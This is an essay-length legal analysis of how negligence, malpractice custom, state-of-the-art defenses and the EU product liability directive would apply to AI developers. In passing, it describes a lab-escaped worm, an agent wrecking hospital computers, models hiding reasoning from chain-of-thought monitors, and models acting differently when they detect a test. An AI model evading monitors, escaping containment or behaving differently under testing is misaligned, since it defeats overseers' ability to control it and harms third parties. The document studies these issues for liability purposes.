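Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, are more cautious. They hand-coded cases and statutes and found that custom still plays a critical role in most states, and often a decisive one. The two accounts partly measure different things, because a state's judges may recite one rule while its trial courts apply another. Peters, who advised the drafters of the American Law Institute's new rules, concedes that an exact count of the states on each side is virtually impossible. For example, Peters listed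 Wisconsin in 2002 among the states that had rejected custom, but in 2024 cited a 2017 Wisconsin decision as an example of strict adherence to it.

There are good reasons to distrust medical custom. Doctors can take as long as a decade to adopt practices that everyone agrees are better. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order more of those tests than other doctors do. Satz and Vertinsky add that drug companies influence doctors' education and the research behind prescribing, so a company can help create the custom that later protects the doctors who prescribe its product.

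The American Law Institute approved its restatement of malpractice law on May 21, 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Doctors still set the standard, and jurors may not substitute their own idea of good medicine. But the standard is now what doctors consider competent, even if many fall short of it. Under a draft comment quoted by Peters, it should be "no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care."

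Custom still carries more weight in medical malpractice than in ordinary negligence. An early draft of the restatement would have presumed that customary practice met the standard. Peters was surprised that the strongest objections came from the plaintiffs' side. The drafters removed the presumption, though the comments described prevailing practice as usually competent. The restatement binds a court only after that court adopts it. States may adopt it at different times, according to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*.

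### Two proposals for AI

Choi would apply the professional standard to an occupation if scientific uncertainty makes its work depend heavily on judgment and makes bad outcomes unavoidable, and if the service is vital to society even when it goes wrong. Choi has argued elsewhere that software developers qualify. For people who build AI models, Choi finds that the first two criteria lean toward professional status, but that AI was not yet essential in early 2024 because going without it did not cause acute hardship, as going without doctors or lawyers would.

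Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now, by analogy with early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was not yet a common or essential means of transport. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, Choi would apply the customary standard where experts cannot agree and judgment is unavoidable, and ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on baseline practices.

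People use AI far more now than when Choi wrote, but wide use does not show that a service is essential. Choi distinguishes vital services from those that are "merely profitable." It is also unclear how this factor applies to a frontier developer's internal work. Millions of people may come to depend on a chatbot without depending on the developer's internal experiments, such as asking an unreleased model to write a computer worm.

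Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, wants to create a profession instead of waiting for a court to recognize one. Engineers would need standardized training and a license to build commercial AI products. They would have to follow technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihoods if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19 patients. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in four weeks, and reviewers found basic errors in their training and testing. One review of 62 tools that read chest scans found none fit for clinical use. Under Sharma's scheme, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice.

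Malpractice liability would give engineers a reason to refuse unsafe instructions. Sharma told Fordham that engineers who could be liable would be "empowered against their employers." This assumes that engineers have the information and authority to prevent harm. At a frontier developer, executives may decide how long to test a model and when to release it, and they may replace an engineer who refuses with another licensed engineer.

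### Do experts disagree?

A customary standard makes most sense where competent people disagree and nobody can show who is right. Choi finds some of this uncertainty in AI, because no theory predicts before training which settings will work best, so engineers rely on trial and error and on what has worked before. But they choose from a fairly narrow range of model structures and training methods, usually start with off-the-shelf code, and can measure a model's errors on data kept out of training. Choi therefore expects AI work to be easier to standardize than conventional software.

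In the later essay on negligence, Choi also notes that AI developers are a small community using similar methods, which should help them agree. The federal government's AI risk framework, however, describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods." Sharma accepts that the field is immature but sees this as the reason to professionalize it, because licensing and common standards would force it to mature.

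Much of this is about how to train a model that works, but many lawsuits will be about precautions. The plaintiff in the worm case would ask why the test machines could reach the internet, not how the engineers set the learning rate. Isolating computers is an older problem than training neural networks, and security experts could probably tell a jury what competent isolation looks like, though they might disagree about whether it would have stopped this worm.

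The protection for minority schools would also be hard to extend to AI developers. A school of thought in medicine has many practitioners and usually a literature that outsiders can criticize. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a "school" might be one company. If courts accepted each company's own method as a respectable minority practice, plaintiffs would find it almost impossible to prove that any of them had departed from custom.

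### Can jurors judge the work?

Peters reviews decades of research on malpractice verdicts and finds little support for the fear that juries cannot handle these cases. Doctors won about half the trials that independent medical reviewers thought the patient should have won, and most of the trials the reviewers considered close. When the reviewers thought the patient's case was weak, juries found for the patient 10 to 20 percent of the time, but reviewers typically disagree with one another 25 to 30 percent of the time. Jurors who cannot choose between experts tend to find for the defendant.

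An AI developer could not count on the same sympathy. Peters thinks doctors benefit from having better lawyers and experts, which a rich company would also have. Peters thinks they also benefit from public suspicion of patients who sue, which would not help a company whose worm had wrecked strangers' computers. But the research suggests that jurors notice the strength of technical evidence and know the limits of their own expertise.

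Technical difficulty does not explain why doctors got special treatment. Jurors regularly judge the design of cars and industrial machinery without having to accept the engineers' customs. Tobey reports in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that American courts have almost universally refused to recognize a claim for software malpractice since the beginning of the computer age. A developer who asked for the professional standard would have to explain why training a neural network deserves deference that courts have refused to other software developers.

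### Is there a profession?

AI engineers need no license or compulsory training, and no board can bar them from practice. An engineer dismissed for recklessness can take a job with a competitor. If courts' deference to a profession's customs depends on the profession disciplining its own members, AI developers do not qualify for it.

Choi argues that licenses, degrees and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient for professional custom to set the standard of care, partly because courts deferred to the customs of doctors and lawyers before those institutions took their present form. The American Law Institute gives such traits more weight in its restatement on economic harm. Even if Choi is right about the history, deference is more dangerous without professional discipline, because a jury that must accept a custom cannot correct it and nobody else would have the job of doing so.

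Sharma's scheme would fill that gap, but legislatures would have to enact it. Sharma says that government lacks the expertise and speed to regulate AI alone and is prone to capture by the industry. Both problems could affect the law creating the licensing body. The body would also need experts, many of whom would come from the companies whose engineers it disciplined. Professional loyalty can also discourage testimony, and Choi acknowledges the risk of a "conspiracy of silence," in which members protect one another in court.

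Medicine's experience casts doubt on trusting a profession to set its own standard of care. Peters argues that courts should no longer defer to medical custom because medicine has become a big business whose financial pressures conflict with patients' interests. Frontier developers already compete for customers and investors, and Sharma agrees that their engineers act on behalf of companies pursuing profit. Sharma would also give engineers a duty to third parties, such as the worm's victims, whom the argument from contract leaves out.

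### Weak custom

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees with Choi that strict liability is the better rule in the near term. Crootof points out that the professional standard could help developers avoid liability if courts adopted it while safety customs were still weak. In March 2023, OpenAI published an account of the harms ChatGPT might cause and its attempts to reduce them. Under ordinary negligence, that document would help prove that the harms were foreseeable, and a jury could find the precautions inadequate. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it could not be liable because it was doing more than most similar companies and more than custom required.

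Choi in effect replied in the essay on negligence, which appeared about two weeks later. Under the customary standard, AI experts would have to state in court what they understand the custom to be, so secret or vague practices would become public. Courts would still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices, which a plaintiff can prove without an expert. Choi compares these to the lists of worst cybersecurity practices that the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to compile, and calls for a similar list for AI.

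This answers only part of the objection. Testimony about a weak custom might embarrass an industry into improving, but it would not compensate the person whose case it defeated. A list of obviously unacceptable practices would catch a developer that ran no tests, but probably not one that ran the same inadequate tests as everybody else. Crootof's example is strongest when the whole industry runs the same inadequate tests.

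Medical malpractice law suggests one limit to the danger. Where there is no settled custom, judges already let experts testify about what they consider good care, and a court could do the same for AI. A developer would then have to show that a real custom permitted what it did, not just that no rule forbade it. The American Law Institute's new test would go further by letting the plaintiff call engineers to testify that the industry's usual practice was not competent.

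Crootof also warns against choosing a standard too early, because a judge's choice can become a precedent that is difficult to change. Courts could reduce this risk by applying professional custom to only some of a developer's decisions. They already judge some medical errors, such as a pharmacist accidentally misfilling a prescription, by the ordinary standard. A court could similarly defer to engineers about how to train a model and let the jury decide whether they should have disconnected the test machines from the internet.

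## Three meanings of the state of the art

Even if a court refuses to treat an AI developer's engineers like doctors, the developer can still argue to the jury that it met the state of the art. Lawyers use that phrase to mean three different things: industry custom, what was technically and economically feasible when the defendant acted, or the best knowledge available at the time, including knowledge of the danger. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another.

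The Hand formula helps distinguish the three meanings. Feasibility mostly affects the burden of a precaution (B). Available knowledge mostly affects how likely (P) and how serious (L) a reasonable company would have expected the accident to be. Custom is only indirect evidence of either.

Most of the leading decisions come from product liability. Courts there had to decide whether jurors should hear state-of-the-art evidence at all in a strict liability trial, which is supposed to be about the product and not how careful its maker was. Their definitions are also useful in negligence, where jurors may normally hear all three kinds of evidence.

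### A boat without a kill switch

In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a partly submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running and the boat circled back. The propeller killed him, but nobody could say whether it struck him as he fell or when the boat returned. His family sued the seller, Boatland of Houston. They argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, a cord that connects the driver to the ignition and stops the motor if the driver goes overboard.

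Racing boats had used homemade kill switches for 30 years. George Horton, who invented a simple model called the "Quick Kill", testified that it had required no technical breakthrough. By the time of the trial, Boatland was installing kill switches. But it had sold Bailey's boat in March 1973, and Horton, who had started work only in November 1972, kept his invention to himself until he got his patent in 1974. Other witnesses said they knew of no kill switches on the market before then. The jury did not find the boat defective.

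In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), an intermediate court ordered a new trial, reasoning that Boatland's evidence concerned only how careful the company had been. A majority of the Texas Supreme Court reinstated the verdict. It distinguished custom from a product's state of the art, which it defined as "the technological environment at the time of its manufacture", including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practical difficulty of putting an idea to use. A plaintiff's best evidence that a safer design was feasible is that somebody was already using it. A defendant can show that the design would have taken time to introduce, cost much more or made the product less useful, and does not have to prove that it was impossible.

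The majority treated Boatland's evidence as proof of limited feasibility, not of custom. The distinction is less clear than the opinion suggests, because the fact that nobody sold kill switches in 1973 fits both descriptions. A dissenting justice of the Texas Supreme Court objected that a dealer's inability to buy a device does not show that the manufacturer could not have supplied one. If manufacturers' own habits explained the shortage, the evidence would allow a manufacturer to "set its own standards for liability".

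A frontier developer is more like the boat's manufacturer than the dealer. It writes much of its own software and can build a safeguard that no vendor sells. The absence of such a safeguard from the market would therefore be weak evidence that it was not feasible, and the dissenting justice's objection would be stronger against an AI company than it was against Boatland.

The majority did not decide what would have happened if the technology had been undisputed and Boatland had shown only that it followed industry custom. In *James Garland Carter v. Massey-Ferguson*, a later case about a logging vehicle without a back-up alarm, the court noted that the Texas Supreme Court had still not decided whether evidence of custom alone was relevant in a strict liability suit.

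### What an expert should have known

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. At the end of a working day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He and his fellow workers believed that the dust dissolved in the lungs. He also developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before his suit went to trial.

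The manufacturers had followed the custom of their industry. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned insulation workers of the danger or tested its products' effects on them. The case depended on what the manufacturers knew or should have known. Feasibility was not much of an issue, because a warning costs very little.

Doctors had recognized asbestosis since the 1920s, and by the mid-1930s they universally accepted that the dust was hazardous. Reports of the disease in American insulation workers began in 1934. A 1945 study found only three cases among men who insulated ships in eastern navy yards and described the work as relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. In 1965, researchers who examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis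 in almost half.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against six manufacturers and held each to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product and test it in proportion to the danger, and may not rely on others "to sound the hue and cry". The jury had found four of the six negligent and all six strictly liable, but the award rested on strict liability because the jury also found the plaintiff, Borel, careless. The court added that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers that reasonable care and foresight would reveal, which is also the rule in negligence, so the expert standard applies to both kinds of claim.

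The 1945 study would be a useful precedent for a plaintiff suing an AI company. A developer may argue that its model passed every safety test before release, but if the tests were too short or too easy to detect the danger, an expert should have noticed, and passing them does not show that the danger was unknown.

### Dangers that nobody could have known

Nine years later, in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that the danger had been unknown to scientists. They claimed that until the 1960s doctors thought only textile mill workers, who breathed much more dust, were at risk. The court assumed that this was true and still ruled against them. It called the state of the art "a negligence defense" because it explains why a defendant was not to blame, and blame is irrelevant in strict liability. The court considered the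 products unsafe without a warning, whether or not anyone could have known to provide one.

The court thought it fairer to spread the cost of injuries among the makers and buyers of a product than to leave it with the victims. It doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year with the right tests. It also noted that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company might escape liability for a danger because it had not paid anyone to look for it.

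That last argument applies strongly to frontier developers, because outsiders can do little research on a model that its developer has not released. But liability encourages useful research only if there is something useful to find. Choi warns that if AI developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them and does not draw out better information.

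*Beshada* did not last long as a general rule. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth turned gray because she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child. Her father, a doctor, said he gave her Declomycin from 1960 until the end of 1963. Its maker, Lederle, argued that it had not known of the side effect, and the jury found for Lederle. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a manufacturer's warnings should normally match the knowledge available when it distributed the product, reasoning that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing".

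Lederle still lost the appeal. The court defined available knowledge to include anything a reasonable expert could have obtained, even complaints from doctors or consumers that no scientist had yet studied. On November 16, 1962, Lederle had written to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing a warning about tooth discoloration for all its tetracycline drugs. The agency replied that there was practically no clinical evidence about Declomycin and at first left that drug out of the warning. Lederle added the warning in December 1963, after the agency approved it. The court held that Lederle could have acted sooner and that no jury could reasonably find that it lacked knowledge in 1963, and it ordered a new trial.

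In *Feldman* the court also moved the burden of proof in strict liability cases about warnings. Because the defendant was the expert and often tested its own products, it now had to prove that the information was not reasonably available. In a negligence suit the plaintiff still had to prove that the defendant knew or should have known of the danger.

Asbestos companies did not benefit from the change. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that state law still denied them the defense and that this did not violate their right to equal protection. Courts elsewhere have more often taken the approach in *Feldman*. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn only if it knew or should have known of the risk. The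 court thought that without this limit a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product.

Frontier developers sued in California could therefore present evidence of what was scientifically known, in strict liability cases over inadequate warnings as well as in negligence cases. The evidence would help them only if an expert looking for the danger could not have found it.

### When the developer knows more than anyone else

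The reasonable person's knowledge is a minimum. A company that knows more must use what it knows, even if a typical competitor would have been ignorant. The Fifth Circuit asked whether a manufacturer was negligent in not passing on its "superior knowledge", and the New Jersey Supreme Court asked what someone with "the superior expertise of the defendant" would have concluded. The standard also varies with the job. Choi suggests that an AI modeler might need the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, while courts might compare a data analyst who cleans training data only to a high school or college graduate.

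A frontier developer usually knows more about its newest model than anyone else because it has the training records, the results of failed tests and the staff reports. Hurwitz and Lu describe this as typical of a young technology, in which knowledge is proprietary and the risks are poorly understood. Even if outside experts honestly testified that nothing in the published literature predicted a failure, the developer could still be liable because an internal report had described it. Lederle's letter to the FDA had the same effect.

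Two developers could therefore take the same precautions against the same danger, and only one of them be negligent. If a laboratory discovers that its models behave differently when they detect a test, the discovery immediately raises the standard for that laboratory. It raises the standard for rivals when the laboratory publishes it, or when they should have discovered it themselves.

The rule can discourage testing, because test results can become evidence against a company that could otherwise say it did not know. The law addresses this with a duty to test, which makes a developer that chose not to look liable for what a reasonable search would have found. But in a negligence suit the plaintiff has to prove what that search would have found, which is difficult without access to the model or any records of the tests that were never run. Putting the burden of proof on manufacturers, as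 the New Jersey court did, would largely solve this problem, but that court's rule applies to strict liability.

In the worm case, the developer might argue that nobody knew about the weakness in its containment. That argument is weak on knowledge, because the developer knew that it had asked for a worm and that isolated systems sometimes leak. It would help the developer more on causation.

### The European defense

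The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it allows the defense of undiscoverable defects. Its definition of "product" expressly includes software. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 of that year to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Courts have not yet applied it.

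Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Following industry custom does not prove this, and neither does the manufacturer's own honest ignorance. The test is stricter than negligence, which excuses a company that made a reasonable search and found nothing. The directive therefore distinguishes dangers that someone could have discovered from dangers that nobody could have. In *Beshada* the New Jersey court thought such a distinction made no sense. It quoted a law professor, Keeton, who asked why a company should pay for a danger that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, member states may depart from the defense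 and hold manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects.

Timing matters more for AI than for most products. The defense depends on the state of knowledge when the manufacturer released the product or while the product was within its control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it at any time, so it would probably have to show that the defect remained undiscoverable up to the accident, not just at release.

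General-purpose models also make it hard to say what "could be discovered" means. Once a chatbot has given someone disastrous advice, the plaintiff can usually show that a tester who typed the same words would have found the problem. The developer will answer that nobody can test every possible conversation. That is a good argument about the cost of testing in a negligence suit, but it is weaker under the directive, where the test is what scientific knowledge allowed, regardless of how much searching a company could afford.

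The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules reduce the advantage a developer has from knowing more about its product than the claimant does.

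But the directive covers fewer people and less damage than American negligence law. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for their profession. A manufacturer that never placed its product on the market or put it into service is exempt, so the directive would probably not help the victims of the worm, which escaped from a laboratory test.

### Must rivals adopt a new monitoring tool?

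Developers supervise their models partly by reading the models' answers and the reasoning written out before them, but this is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

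Some of the methods are public. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a better way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. They released their code but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Suppose no rival runs a comparable monitor. A rival's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and destroys some of them, and its written reasoning contains no sign of what it is about to do. The hospital sues for negligence and argues that the rival should have monitored the model's internal activity.

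If the state of the art means industry custom, the rival met it, because one company's practice is not a custom. The hospital can still win without showing that most developers use the monitor, because Hand held a tug owner liable even though he could find only one line that supplied its tugs with radios.

If "state of the art" means what was feasible, the hospital has good evidence, since Anthropic was already using such a monitor. The rival can reply, as Boatland did, that an invention is not the same as a working product. It would have to adapt the published method to its own model, pay for the extra computing and deal with false alarms. This argument is much stronger for a rival that had two weeks to do the work than for one that had a year. The rival cannot say, as Boatland could, that the inventor kept the idea secret. Lack of expertise would also be a poor excuse for some rivals. Nanda,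 Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward solving practical problems.

If the phrase means the best available knowledge, the rival has a weak case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published warnings that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and a court would expect an expert to have read them. The rival must also answer for whatever its own tests showed. Choi's view that a reasonable modeler need not adopt cutting-edge research gives the rival some protection for declining a new technique, but not for ignoring a danger that the research has revealed.

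The monitor's unreliability helps the rival more on causation than on breach. Suppose a monitor costs $2 million a year and would catch 30 percent of incidents that together cause an expected $20 million of harm. It would prevent $6 million of harm for $2 million, so under the Hand formula the rival should have installed it, even as a second line of defense. But the hospital has to show that the monitor would more likely than not have prevented its own injury, and a 30 percent chance is not enough. If the rival kept the model and the inputs, the hospital could strengthen its case with a test that is seldom possible after a shipwreck, by asking the court to have an expert run the monitor on the records of the incident and see whether it would have raised an alarm.

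As of December 2026, rivals therefore probably have no duty to adopt this tool, but they do need a reasonable response to the problem it addresses. They could build a different monitor, limit what agents can reach, or require a person to approve risky actions. The hospital would have a stronger case arguing for one of those precautions, which are easier to explain to a jury and do not depend on a technique that its own developers call unreliable. The argument for requiring the tool will improve if it becomes more accurate and cheaper.

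European law would put less weight on the rival's failure to copy Anthropic. Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one is on the market. The published method could still weaken the rival's defense, because it adds to the objective state of scientific knowledge whether or not any other developer uses it. If reading the model's internal activity would have revealed the defect, the rival could not argue that no known method would have found it.

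Anthropic would face a different problem if one of its own agents caused the damage. If its monitor's records showed an alarm that staff ignored, they would prove that the company had actual notice of the danger. It would then make no difference that its rivals had no such monitor.

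## Arguments for and against deferring to industry practice

Under the T.J. Hooper rule, jurors hear what an industry usually does and decide how much weight to give it. Some judges and scholars think that courts should often let custom determine whether a company took reasonable care. Others see problems with using custom even as evidence. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the injured person had dealings with the company before the injury.

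### The case for deference

Companies usually know what a precaution costs and achieves far better than jurors who hear about it for a few days. They may also have a stronger incentive to get the answer right. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, summarizes Epstein's theory that people who deal with each other repeatedly have to consider each other's interests, so the practices they settle on tend to be efficient. A court, by contrast, has "inferior knowledge and a weaker incentive to get things right". Epstein adds that people need a high level of certainty in their ordinary affairs, which delicate judgments about borderline cases cannot provide.

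A known custom also tells each company what it can expect from the others. In April 1988 a tug crew tied a barge loaded with lumber to a dock on the Chicago Sanitary and Ship Canal. The dock's operator, TDI, received about one barge a year and employed nobody who knew about moorings. Nobody checked the ropes, and almost five days later the barge broke loose and hit another dock and two boats, causing slightly more than $100,000 in damage. The trial judge blamed both companies and assigned two-thirds of the fault to the barge's owner, National Marine.

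In *Rodi Yachts, Incorporated v. National Marine, Incorporated* (1993), Judge Posner sent the case back for better findings. By custom, a barge's owner ties it up securely and the dock's operator inspects the ropes afterward. Posner held that National Marine, the barge's owner, was entitled to rely on TDI, the dock's operator, to follow this custom. If TDI did not intend to inspect the ropes, it should have told National Marine, which might have added one. If National Marine could not rely on the custom, both companies would have to pay for the same precaution.

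Custom can also reflect experience that juries lack. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of railroads, whose trade associations worked out technical standards for couplers, brakes and signals. Those standards had become part of federal regulation by the early twentieth century.

### Customers and strangers

Posner would defer to industry custom only when the people at risk are the industry's own customers. A company that endangers its customers may lose them or have to charge them less, so the market sets a level of care that reflects what both sides want. Courts then mainly have to make sure that each company meets it. Strangers don't buy from the company, so its industry has a financial reason to protect them only if they can sue.

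Epstein accepts a similar limit in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (2008), writing that "no custom should bind strangers to its formation" if it leaves them worse off.

*Rodi Yachts* involved both relationships. The owners of the damaged dock and boats were strangers, and Posner accepted that the custom for preventing runaway barges might be too lax to protect them. In the dispute between the two companies, however, he told the trial judge to concentrate on custom and not to feel compelled "to conduct a cost-benefit analysis of barge transportation from the ground up". He did so partly because both companies were liable to strangers, which encouraged them to divide the work of preventing accidents sensibly. His deference to custom between the companies therefore depended partly on courts not deferring to it when a stranger sued.

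Posner and the economist William Landes had earlier used the same theory to criticize Hand, because the cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* were customers. If a safety device costs much less than it is worth to customers, they argued, "it is impossible to understand why the device is not customary in the industry."

One possible explanation, from Hemel's draft article *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), is that nobody has found out whether the device is worth its price. In Hemel's example, a tug without a radio faces expected losses of 10. A radio costs 7 and will reduce those losses by either 9 or 1, with equal odds. It saves 5 on average, so a sensible owner does not buy it. A study costing 2 would show which figure is right. An owner who paid for it would face an expected total cost of 11, which is 2 for the study plus an average of 9 for the better choice given its results. Doing nothing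 costs 10, so the owner does not pay for the study. But its results would save every other owner 1 on average, so it would be worthwhile for any trade with three or more tugs. Since competitors could copy the answer for free, nobody has enough reason to find it.

Underinvestment in research should be a smaller problem for frontier developers than for tug owners, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can recover the cost of a good deal of research from its own business. It will still spend too little on research that mainly protects people who are not its customers.

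### Why custom among AI developers may be too lax

Competition gives frontier developers a reason to limit some precautions. If one company spends an extra month testing a model, a rival may release first and take its customers, so developers may be unwilling to test for longer alone even if each might prefer that all of them did. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could have a contagion effect, weakening the others' incentives to be careful. If courts deferred to custom, each company could defend itself by pointing to a low standard that its rivals had helped to create.

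Industry custom in AI also rests on little experience. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards are arriving before the accidents and lawsuits that have usually shaped standards in other fields. Frontier developers replace their models so often that a lesson learned from one may not apply to the next. The record is almost useless for rare disasters, because an industry that has never caused a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky, and no one can tell which from its custom.

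This objection is weaker for precautions that are older than AI, such as isolating computers and logging access. Jurors can reasonably give customs about those precautions more weight than customs about testing a model for deception.

### The penalty for unusual precautions

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts already rely too much on custom, and that this reliance taxes innovators and subsidizes companies that copy conventional technology.

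In their example, Jane, a doctor, invents a way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries. Her method permanently damages the spines of 2 percent of patients, while the usual method, which costs the same, damages those of 5 percent. Among 1,000 patients, Jane's method would injure 20 people instead of 50. But doctors who injure 50 people in the customary way may win every lawsuit, while doctors who adopt Jane's method may have to compensate all 20 they injure, so Jane may decide not to pursue her method.

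Parchomovsky and Stein think rules of evidence make this worse. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, a defendant who took the conventional precautions can more easily persuade a court that the accident was not a sign of negligence. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which may prevent an innovator from explaining why a new method is better. Parchomovsky and Stein propose that courts either compare costs and benefits without giving custom any special status, or give innovations the same status as custom.

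They concede that relying on custom makes trials simpler and more predictable and protects defendants from jurors' whims. They answer that these benefits cannot exceed the total value of all tort suits, while the value of innovation is "virtually limitless." But the benefits should be weighed only against the innovation that the use of custom prevents, and they accept that many innovations appear anyway.

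The argument that deferring to custom discourages innovation is strongest where custom defines the standard of care, as it traditionally did in medicine. Parchomovsky and Stein say that courts presume a defendant who departs from a safety custom to be negligent. The Restatement treats departure only as evidence of negligence, so a doctor who used a new method could show the jury that it injures fewer people. She would still have to persuade them in a case brought by a patient whom the usual method might not have hurt.

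For AI, the argument implies that developers will hesitate to replace a familiar safeguard with a better one. Suppose every developer uses a filter that scans a model's answers and misses 5 percent of dangerous ones. One company replaces it with a monitor of the model's internal activity that misses 2 percent. If a criminal gets a dangerous answer past the monitor, the victim's lawyer will ask why the company abandoned a safeguard that all its rivals kept. The company would be safer in court if it ran both, even if the money spent on the filter would prevent more harm elsewhere. This legal risk should be small where no custom exists yet, as with many AI safety methods.

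### How cautious companies raise the standard

Gibson uses the term "doctrinal feedback" for the way people who do more than the law requires can raise the legal standard. A doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might blame her if it turned out to be cancer. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes customary, and a doctor who omits it is negligent. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then order a biopsy too, and the process starts again.

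The effect occurs only if a legal standard follows what people do and people consistently do more or less than it demands. Gibson explains the second condition with John Calfee and Richard Craswell's work on how people respond to vague legal rules. People tend to take too much care when extra care costs little and they might be held liable even after behaving properly, and too little when carelessness is profitable and they will probably escape liability. The standard can therefore become laxer as well as stricter. Gibson imagines a speed limit that resets itself to the average speed of the past day's traffic. It will creep down if drivers fear tickets and up if they seldom get them.

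In criticizing Epstein, Gibson argues that custom is most useful as a guide when the law is vague, but vague law also leads people to take the wrong amount of care, and their mistakes then become the custom.

Fear of lawsuits can also spread useful techniques, as it did with X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated their medical use in 1895, and doctors were at first reluctant to rely on them. But courts soon accepted X-ray pictures as evidence in malpractice cases. According to Hurwitz and Lu, surgeons were advised to use X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly for their own protection, and X-rays became standard practice.

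Gibson expects the effect to be weaker outside medicine, because an ordinary jury can decide that a common precaution is unnecessary. The effect would become stronger if courts applied the professional standard to AI developers. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so two or three of them could establish a custom, whereas in medicine that would take thousands of doctors.

Whether industry custom is too strict or too lax probably depends on the precaution. Among AI developers, it could become too strict about what chatbots say and too lax about testing. Making a chatbot refuse questions about drug doses costs its developer little and avoids some lawsuits. If every developer did this, jurors might come to see answering as careless, even though good answers would help many people. Long tests and strict limits on what agents can do are expensive, and a developer that skimps on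 them may never face a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Gibson's argument is compatible with Parchomovsky and Stein's, because Gibson's doctors add an ultrasound to the usual care, while Jane replaces the usual care with her own method. Using custom as evidence makes it legally safer for a company to add precautions than to replace one with another, so a developer's safeguards may accumulate without anyone removing those that have stopped working.

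### A user, a business customer and a bystander

Suppose a man pays for a chatbot subscription, follows the chatbot's advice about combining two medicines, and falls seriously ill. He has a contract with the developer and can switch to a rival, but he had no chance to negotiate the terms and probably could not have compared the developers' testing. Market pressure protects customers best against faults they notice, such as frequent wrong answers. It does little to prevent rare, severe harms, because most customers never see one before they choose a chatbot. A jury therefore has some reason to trust industry custom on the chatbot's everyday reliability, but much less on the failure that made him ill.

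A large manufacturer that hires the same developer's agent to run its machinery is in a much better position. Its lawyers can ask how the developer tested the agent and demand an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. If the agent wrecks a machine and the contract does not mention the risk, the manufacturer can fairly expect customary care and perhaps nothing more. The argument for deference is strongest here, but it assumes that the manufacturer could choose another developer. If the few frontier developers all offer similar terms and take similar precautions, threatening to leave gives the manufacturer little leverage. A small business that accepts the standard terms is in much the same position as the man with the subscription.

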